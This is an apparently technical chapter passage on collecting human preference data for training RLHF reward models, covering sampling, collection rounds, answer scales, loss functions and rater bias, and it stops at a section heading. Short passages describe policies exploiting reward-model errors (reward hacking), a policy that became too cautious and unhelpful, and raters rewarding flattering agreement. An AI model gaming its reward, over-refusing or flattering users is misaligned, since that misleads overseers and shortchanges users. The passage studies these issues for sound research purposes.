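In reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use the term more loosely to mean responses from the current family of models. These responses typically come from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) taken just before the next stage of training.

The argument for on-policy data is that models tend to produce different kinds of responses, and a reward model needs to judge the kinds produced by the policy it will train. Touvron and colleagues accepted this argument and described the aim of reward modeling as learning people's preferences about Llama 2-Chat's outputs, not about the outputs of models in general.

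Responses from other models are also easier to obtain and more diverse, according to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey. For human comparisons on image tasks, Meta sampled responses from a pool of the best recent models, updated weekly (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Even for Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues kept open datasets in the training mix. They had started with these datasets before their own labels arrived, found that they did no harm, and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

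Some of the evidence for on-policy data comes from DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own responses came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from a different model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. This result may not apply to reward models, because DPO trains the policy directly on the responses, whereas a reward model only learns to score them.

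In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models directly by training a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO using 17 reward models. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on their benchmark.

| Reward model | How many | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
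| Built from a Tulu model, with the policy's prompts in its training data | 9 | 50–69% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from a Tulu model, without those prompts | 2 | 66–67% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, with those prompts | 3 | 69–73% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at picking responses, yet they barely raised the policy's score above the 54.1 it had before PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct even share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

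Lambert cites this study as evidence for on-policy preference data, but that goes further than the experiment, because Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's starting point and training data and did not separately test who wrote the labelled responses. The second row also compares just two reward models, whose data probably differed in more than the prompts. Adding that outside data to the Tulu data did no harm, with scores of 59.8 to 60.4 after PPO. A collector can therefore reasonably use a varied pool if it also includes prompts and responses close to those the policy will receive and generate.

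### How many responses, and how far apart

Two responses per prompt suit a live conversation, and raters rarely see more than four. Sampling more responses than raters will see gives the collector a wider choice of what to show them. When Touvron and colleagues sampled up to 100 responses per prompt, the highest reward score kept rising with the number of samples, while the median stayed the same.

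Training also makes a policy's responses more alike, so the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each next word, may need adjusting between rounds. Touvron and colleagues found that when they drew 10 to 100 responses from a trained Llama 2-Chat model, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest-scoring ones.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) favour pairs in which one response is much better than the other. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, removed the pairs whose two responses it scored similarly, and trained new reward models on the rest. GPT-4 judged policies trained with the new reward models to be better than those trained with the original, despite the smaller dataset. GPT-4 also gave more consistent answers on pairs with larger gaps in quality.

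Their theoretical argument is weaker. A single label treats the winner as if every rater would choose it, and Lin and colleagues calculate how far this moves the loss from its average over many raters. They conclude that large, consistent gaps reduce the error. However, their formula multiplies two averages as if they were independent, when both depend on the gap. For a single pair whose winner scores Δ higher, the error is

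$$\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

This is 0 for a tie, peaks at about 0.28 when the gap is 1.3, and falls to 0.14 when the gap is 3. The calculation therefore favours large gaps over moderate ones, but it gives no reason to discard ties.

Responses of similar quality are harder for both raters and reward models to compare. The Llama 2 helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of raters' choices when they called one response significantly better, and 54.7% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. This makes sense early on, while the policy still makes obvious mistakes. Once it no longer does, it can improve only through finer distinctions, so pairs with a wide gap in quality are a good starting point, but later rounds will need closer pairs.

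### Why ordinary sampling gives raters too little choice

Two responses can be worded differently and still offer no real choice. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model gives only secular replies, comparing them cannot reveal this difference in preference.

They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how common the problem is. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was Llama's default response, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent opposing values and a balanced position. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival (economic and physical security).

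People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then collected responses to the same prompts from 21 language models, and the English responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends. They matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

Ordinary sampling draws each response independently, so a model that strongly favors one kind of response keeps producing it. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included a traditional one. If each draw had the same chance q of being traditional, then 1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15, which makes q about 4%. The collector would then need about 23 draws for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

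Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction named neither value, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

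They then tested whether models could learn more from these responses. GPT-4o labelled responses to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, and the researchers used the labels to fine-tune two Llama models. With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time. Using many models therefore doesn't guarantee varied responses, because the models may share the same tendencies.

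GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the choice of responses limited learning, but not how much choosing them better would improve data from real raters. None of the methods trained a separate reward model, and responses written to differ from one another may be less typical of what the policy would write. Community Alignment addresses this in the first turn by showing raters three negatively correlated responses and one default Llama response. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English.

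### Collecting in rounds

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, points out that the first labels cover responses from a starting model, which mostly earn low rewards. Collecting labels again on the improved model's responses adds data on higher-reward responses.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its responses, added these to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Their helpfulness data came from three sources.

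| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n from the starting model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Trained policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy fell from one source to the next even though the final reward model was trained on all three. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the growing difficulty of telling good responses apart.

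They had also seen reward models become less reliable as the policy changed. They split the data from the first two sources in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of them. The two reward models gave the policies similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, and the gap grew. In the later rounds, crowdworkers' preferences between policies also differed from the reward model's predictions, in significant part because of distribution shift.

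To test whether new rounds of collection were worth the effort, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on equal amounts of comparison data, then trained a policy with each. One reward model used about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

This is good evidence that updating the responses helps, but it doesn't show why. The mixture was more varied as well as more recent, and the raters may have improved during the project. The team also wanted variety, so they often had several versions of the policy answering raters at once, because training narrows a policy's range of responses.

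Meta followed a similar schedule on a larger scale in 2023. Raters for Llama 2 supplied about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert puts the number of batches at 14. Touvron and colleagues used the comparisons to train five successive versions of the chat model. They had raters compare responses from the latest versions so that the reward model stayed accurate as the chat model's responses changed. As the chat models improved, raters more often found the two responses nearly equal.

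When Touvron and colleagues trained the third version only on the second version's highest-scoring responses, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. They report that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they give no figures. These responses were used to train the policy and were not comparisons for the reward model, but the result is still a reason to keep older data.

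Rounds are large because retraining a language model is expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a typical round. The developer first updates two policies using all the data so far. The developer then draws a random prompt, takes one response from each policy and asks for a preference, repeating these steps until the batch is complete before updating the policies again.

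### Buying the data

Most teams buy comparisons from a vendor, and the contract sets the timetable. Under the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches over six weeks. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer will discard much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

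This leaves little time for mistakes. The buyer's training and evaluation systems have to be ready before the first delivery, or the buyer won't be able to tell the vendor what to change. Postponing is also difficult, because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert describes teams that reach the final weeks without a better model and have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models they don't trust. For a first contract, a developer would benefit from testing the whole process on a small batch.

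Few teams can avoid these costs by using public data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. One obstacle is that vendors' standard contracts often forbid publication. Developers also publish little about their methods. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found that Meta explained how it mixed open and private preference data for Llama 2 but not in its follow-up work.

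Many new teams therefore use AI-generated labels or ready-made reward models. Public human preference data can still help a project get started, as it did for Llama 2, but it covers responses from other models or from people, so it can't show how raters would judge a new policy's particular faults.

### Exploration and adaptation as alternatives to new rounds

An ordinary new round of collection covers whatever responses the current policy happens to write. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue for more deliberate exploration, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length and a fixed dataset is very unlikely to cover them evenly. They propose collecting data in batches with two policies. One follows the current best estimate of the reward, and the other is a variant of the first that explores.

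Online exploration provably helps if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a 34.79% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, and beat many larger models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many human labels exploration would save.

Deliberate exploration may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues for simply using the best policy under the current reward estimate. The KL penalty is one reason this could work. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength is β, the best policy gives every response at least e^(−1/β) times its starting probability, so it can still produce anything the starting model could. With β = 0.1, however, that minimum is about 1/22,000 of the starting probability, so some useful responses could remain too rare for raters to see. Deliberate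 exploration is most attractive when the policy has settled into a narrow style and raters see nearly identical pairs.

Another option is to adapt the reward model without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a method for this called DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from one domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from another, such as Korean. The language model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. One output layer learns to predict the labelled preferences from the embeddings, and a second measures how far apart the two domains are. Training adjusts the embeddings to bring the domains together, so that what the reward model learned from the labels also applies to the unlabelled text.

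Wu and Choudhury derive the bound

$$\text{error}_{\text{target}}\;\le\;\text{error}_{\text{source}}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts. DIAL reduces both terms. The next table shows DIAL's results, averaged over languages, topics or data splits.

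| Change of domain | Labels from the old domain only | DIAL | Labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean text to noisy internet text | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as real labels for translation, but closed less than a fifth of the gap for long essays. A likely explanation is that translating an answer leaves most of what makes it good unchanged, while a long essay has qualities, such as overall structure, that a short argument can't show.

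These experiments changed the domain but kept the same policy. A developer could also apply DIAL to a new policy, since unlabelled responses cost almost nothing to obtain, but this could hide faults in the reward model. A policy that exploits the reward model writes responses that differ from the labelled ones precisely where the score is wrong, and DIAL would make their embeddings resemble those of good labelled responses. DIAL is therefore most useful for languages or topics where labels are unavailable, while a changed policy calls for new comparisons.

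### Signs that a new round is due

Two warning signs require no new labels. The first is disagreement between reward models trained on separate halves of the data, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. If one reward model's score keeps rising while the policy trains and the other's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the first. Agreement is less informative because both halves came from the same older models, so the two reward models may share errors.

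The second is a policy whose scores lie at or above the top of the labelled range. Bai and colleagues found that their policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores were well within range. The policy was too cautious and not helpful enough. Developers can also use this kind of comparison to decide which kind of prompt to include in the next round.

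A small set of new human comparisons gives stronger evidence. Suppose the reward model scores the new policy's responses 1 point higher than the old policy's on every prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that raters will prefer the new policy 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the reward model has overestimated the improvement.

Developers can also track the reward model's accuracy on each new batch. Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for this. With true accuracy near 65%, a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points between batches could easily be chance. A larger fall may mean that the reward model has fallen behind the policy, or only that the responses in each pair have become closer in quality. Comparing accuracy among pairs with the same strength of preference helps to separate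 these explanations. If accuracy has fallen even on choices that raters call clear, the reward model has fallen behind.

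## Writing the question: instructions, answer scales and working conditions

A new round of labels helps only if raters answer the question the developer meant to ask. Answer formats differ in how much work they require from raters and how much of each answer the developer can use for training.

| Form of answer | The rater's work | What reaches the loss | What usually goes unused |
|---|---|---|---|
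| Choice between two | Read both responses and pick one | The winner | Nothing, but the rater can't express strength |
| Graded preference | Pick one and mark how much better it is | The winner, and the strength if the loss has a term for it | The strength, under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss |
| Ranking of K responses | Read K responses and sort them | K(K−1)/2 winners | Nothing, but the rater can't express the gaps between neighbours |
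| Separate ratings | Score each response, often on several qualities | The scores, or the difference between them | Scores on the secondary qualities |
| Written reason | Explain the choice in a few sentences | Usually nothing | The text |

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response seems to add little time. In a small experiment in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), with five raters per format, a plain choice took 45 seconds and a five-point scale took 53 seconds. Reading can take far longer than marking an answer. Raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) needed a median of 5.2 minutes to read two 450-word stories and rate them on six dimensions.

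Developers have often recorded how strongly raters preferred a response and then ignored that information. Lambert says that Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale, with four strengths of preference for each response and no midpoint, but reduced every answer to a binary label. A slight preference and a strong one for the same response therefore produced identical training examples.

The strength of a rater's preference also gives some indication of its reliability. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, and "slightly better" judgments were less consistent than "much better" ones. The researchers then tested reward models only on the "much better" comparisons. This reduces noise in the test labels but leaves out the fine distinctions that matter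 once a policy has improved.

### Whether to allow ties

A tie option lets raters report that they see no difference. Training can count a tie as half a win for each response, which pulls the two rewards together. But raters may also choose a tie to avoid thinking.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gave raters no option to mark a tie. Raters chose one of three strengths of preference for either response, or marked both responses as invalid. If two responses seemed tied in every other respect, the instructions told raters to prefer the shorter one. This records indifference as a preference for the shorter response, which a reward model could learn as a general preference for brevity.

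Near-ties returned when the team averaged three raters' answers for each pair. About 22% of the averages rounded to zero, and the team dropped those pairs from training. An average rounded to zero if, for example, two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. Such pairs are still informative because they suggest that the reward gap is small.

### How the strength of a preference enters the loss

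Let Δ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the other. The ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ). Developers have modified it in three main ways:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\qquad\quad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)\qquad\quad -p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The margin loss (left) trains the model toward a gap of more than m. The scaled loss (middle) multiplies the loss for a strong preference by m. The soft-label loss (right) treats the rater's answer as if only a fraction p of raters would agree with it. The next table gives the loss when a rater calls one response much better, with m = 3 and p = 0.95.

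| Reward model's gap Δ | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 1.26 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 2.90 |

The margin loss is high even when the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher. The scaled loss comes mainly from serious reversals. Soft labels give each grade a target score gap, such as 2.9 for p = 0.95 and 0.6 for p = 0.65, so the gap can't grow indefinitely when raters are unanimous.

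Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers pick m and p by hand, without a model of how raters choose a grade. They propose ordinal regression, which divides the range of possible reward gaps into intervals, one per grade, and learns the boundaries from the data. Suppose the boundaries on a five-point scale are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The chance of "A slightly better" is then

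$$\sigma(2-1)-\sigma(0.5-1)\approx 0.35$$

The same calculation gives 27% for "A much better", 20% for a tie and 18% for the two grades that favour B. A tie is the middle interval, so it needs no special treatment.

Afsharrad and colleagues report results as good as or better than those from the hand-tuned losses. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time, though this is a lenient test on a scale with few levels.

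### Ratings against preferences

Wang and colleagues compared ratings with preferences on the same prompts and responses. Three to five raters first scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then gave a graded preference and wrote a reason for it. After filtering, about 6,800 pairs remained for training on preferences. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses.

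| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Preferences with written reasons | 88.1 |

The best score from ratings alone and the best from preferences alone differ by 0.3 points. That difference is too small to show that either is better, because sampling error on a benchmark of this size is around half a point and the team chose its settings and checkpoints by their benchmark scores. Preferences matched ratings only when the loss made good use of how strong each preference was.

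Combining ratings with preferences gave the best result. One reason may be that five-point ratings are coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Raters always gave their ratings first, and scoring each response may have made their preferences more careful, so the experiment can't show which format to collect if the budget covers only one.

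However, ratings do not substitute well for comparisons. When Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into comparisons, the new data did not improve a reward model already trained on the ratings. A policy scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 32.6 after DPO on the converted comparisons, and 40.4 after DPO on the direct preferences.

Raters may judge responses differently when they see them side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores for responses shown singly and in pairs, and the two methods gave inconsistent rankings on 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties between coarse scores may account for part of the inconsistency, but the researchers suggest that raters attend to different qualities in the two settings.

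One clear advantage of ratings is that they fix the zero point, which comparisons leave open, so a developer can keep every response with a predicted helpfulness of at least 3. By contrast, the best preference-trained model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

Written reasons did not improve accuracy. A model trained with these reasons to write a comparison before naming the winner scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. The dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure, so a more structured format might do better.

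Raters' reasons are more useful for checking what they pay attention to. When a language model classified the explanations, 90% discussed qualities such as relevance, clarity or truthfulness. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a matching writing style. These results are encouraging, but raters may not notice that flattery has swayed them, and are unlikely to write it down if they do.

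### Why a ranking is worth less than its comparisons

Many of the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses follow from the others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits.

Comparisons from the same ranking also share errors. Each of the K responses appears in K−1 comparisons, so a rater who misses a serious mistake and ranks the worst of nine responses first gets eight comparisons wrong. All 36 comparisons also depend on one rater's reading of one prompt. Averaging the loss over all the comparisons from a prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues did, stops a long ranking from counting many times more than a short one.

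Ranking is still efficient for the rater, who can sort nine responses with about 19 well-chosen pairwise judgements instead of comparing all 36 pairs. It suits prompts that take a long time to read or check. If prompts are short and plentiful, the same effort will usually improve the reward model more when spread over new prompts.

### What the instructions should settle

Raters need to know what to do when good qualities conflict. Suppose a user asks for a list of five novels by an author who wrote only three. One response lists five titles, two of them invented. The other lists the three real novels and explains why there are no more.

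OpenAI published its instructions for the InstructGPT raters, which changed during the project. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for the reward model, they asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations of the policy, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, though a much more helpful response could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

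The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published rank four qualities:

1. following the instructions in the prompt
2. correctness
3. formatting
4. clarity

The guidelines tell raters to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer a response that expresses uncertainty if a question has no definite answer. They also define the grades. "Slightly better" is only for responses that are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, while a correct response should be rated "much better" than an incorrect one. Such definitions are essential if the loss uses preference strength, because otherwise one rater's "much better" may be another's "better".

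Even detailed rules can conflict. The guidelines rank following instructions above correctness, which might favour the list of five in the example of the novels. But they also tell raters to prefer a response that challenges a false premise. Before the main collection starts, a collector can find such conflicts by having a few raters try the instructions on difficult cases and explain their answers.

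When instructions don't state the criteria, raters supply their own. Bai and colleagues largely left crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although they have answered different questions. Asking raters to explain their choices might reveal the problem, but repeating the questions won't, because each rater can apply their own interpretation consistently.

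The missing criteria can also be hard for outsiders to reconstruct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that technical reports often justify their choice of instructions and answer format only partly or not at all.

### Making answers fit the assumed model

A collector can encourage raters to follow the preference model that training assumes, instead of finding a model that describes the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then chose between two short paths from the same starting point.

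They could judge a path by its partial return, the points earned along it, or by its regret, the points lost through poor decisions:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here V*(s) is the highest total the vehicle can still earn from position s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest total if it first makes move a.

Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 44. Path A makes three moves straight towards the goal, so it earns −3 and has no regret. Path B collects a coin and earns −2, but it ends seven moves from the goal. The best possible total is now 41, so its regret is 3. The logistic model predicts that 73% of people will prefer B if they choose by partial return, and that 95% will prefer A if they choose by regret.

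The researchers tried to move people towards each rule. "Yes" in the table means a statistically significant shift compared with a control group.

| Change to the procedure | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
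| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not clearly |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule based on expected outcomes. This wording significantly moved answers towards regret instead, so anyone collecting preferences needs to test the effect of a new wording before relying on it.

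The changes usually also improved the learned rewards. One exception was partial return: people taught to use it followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from the control group's answers. Answers can fit the assumed model and still not determine the reward well.

The evidence for changing the question is weak. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, but each group's answers came from only nine or ten people, so the results may look more certain than they are. Most language-model training also treats a whole response as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between the rules.

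A deeper objection is that these methods change the preference they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that the methods leave a person's underlying reward alone and change only how the person turns it into a choice. That distinction is reasonable in their game, because the researchers taught everyone the reward. When people judge a reply about grief or politics, there is no known reward to check their choices against. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research in which people form preferences while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Changing the question may therefore change the preference itself.

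The objection is strong for contested values and weaker for technical tasks, but it isn't a reason to prefer a supposedly neutral question. "Which do you prefer?" also leaves raters to choose a standard, and in the driving game they leaned towards regret without any prompting. Since any wording influences the answer, collectors should choose one that gets the information they need, rather than one that makes the answers fit the loss. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that separate datasets could answer separate questions. With a lottery, for example, judgements of partial return would show that winning is better than losing, while judgements of regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

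### Conversations and the prompt's author

Whether raters judge immediate or eventual results matters more in a conversation, where a clarifying question delays the answer but may make it much better. Instructions for conversations should therefore specify whether to judge a reply on its own or by where it is likely to lead.

Lambert notes that collectors usually ask for a preference only on the final turn of a conversation, though they can ask at every turn, as Bai and colleagues did. The developer can then train on each turn as a separate prompt with the earlier conversation attached. As with a ranking, comparisons from the same conversation are not independent, since they share a rater and much of their text. Long conversations will dominate the data unless the developer limits their weight.

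The person who wrote a prompt knows what it meant, which is a good reason to have them judge the replies. An outsider has to guess whether "make it shorter" meant two sentences or half a page. But Lambert points out that prompt writers may reward agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an analysis of existing preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

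A workable compromise is to let prompt writers judge replies during the conversation, then have other raters judge a sample of the same pairs. If prompt writers prefer agreeable replies much more often than the other raters do, the collector can use the other raters' judgements for prompts that express an opinion and keep the prompt writers' judgements for the rest.

### Fatigue, time pressure and strain

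Some evidence suggests that raters' behaviour changes as they work, though little of it comes from preference data. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. For two of the three, long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is consistent with people answering without much thought, but three people are too few to show how common that is.

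Preference collectors can use a similar check if they randomise which response appears first. A rater who chooses each side half the time should pick the same side about twice in a row on average, so much longer runs suggest inattention or a habit of picking one side. Randomising also guards against order effects. Wang and colleagues found that the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

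Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one unusually fast rater, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and found that removing this rater barely changed the results. Ghafouri and colleagues plausibly argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they do not measure how many preferences it reverses.

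Estimates of how much fatigue reduces raters' accuracy are mostly assumptions. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates raters who get worse each time they pass a threshold of work, by 2% in one example, because the researchers found no measured values for specific tasks. An assumed figure like this is a poor basis for setting the length of a shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distress could bias labels in a consistent direction. Raters under prolonged strain might prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the sympathetic response by δ, the overall chance rises from p₀ to

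$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.12. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the sympathetic response rather than the other by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. More labels collected under the same conditions would not remove the bias, and held-out labels from the same raters would share it.

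These numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. Their planned pilot would measure emotional style in three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused any difference between the versions.

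A collector could test the idea more directly by recording when each rater works, what they have recently read and when they take breaks. Showing some identical pairs both early and late in a shift, in random order, would help separate changes in the rater from changes in the material. If late answers are only less consistent, shorter shifts may be enough. If they move in one direction, particularly after distressing prompts, that is evidence of the bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

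## Choosing raters: what expertise adds

Clear instructions and short shifts can't give raters knowledge they lack. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug, and a rater has to choose between two answers. A rater without medical training may guess, which adds random error. Most such raters may also trust the more confident answer, which is a shared bias. Or they may prefer the gentler answer where a doctor prefers the blunter one, because they and the doctor value different things. An expert's label can differ from a non-expert's for any of these reasons, but having more non-experts label the same comparison reduces only the random error.

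### Random error and majority votes

Suppose that n raters each pick the better response with probability p, independently of one another. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five raters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is 68% (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for exactly four and 7.8% for all five).

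| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

It takes a majority vote of about 25 to 27 non-experts who are each right 60% of the time to match one expert who is right 85% of the time. If the non-experts are right 70% of the time, seven are enough. If they are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate.

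A developer rarely needs to be sure about any single comparison, because the reward model learns from thousands. If the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, a label from a rater with accuracy p carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information about which is better. That is 0.029 bits for the 60% rater and 0.39 for the expert, about 13 times as much. If non-experts label separate comparisons instead of voting on the same one, the number of their labels needed to match one expert label is therefore closer to 13 than to 25, and the reward model also learns from more prompts.

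Random error also does limited damage to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who choose the better response 85% of the time imply a reward gap of 1.73, and a rate of 60% implies a gap of 0.41. Both gaps favour the better response, so with enough labels best-of-n would pick that response in either case. Raters who choose it only 40% of the time imply a gap of −0.41, and more of their labels only make the wrong ranking more certain.

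### Why shared bias does not average out

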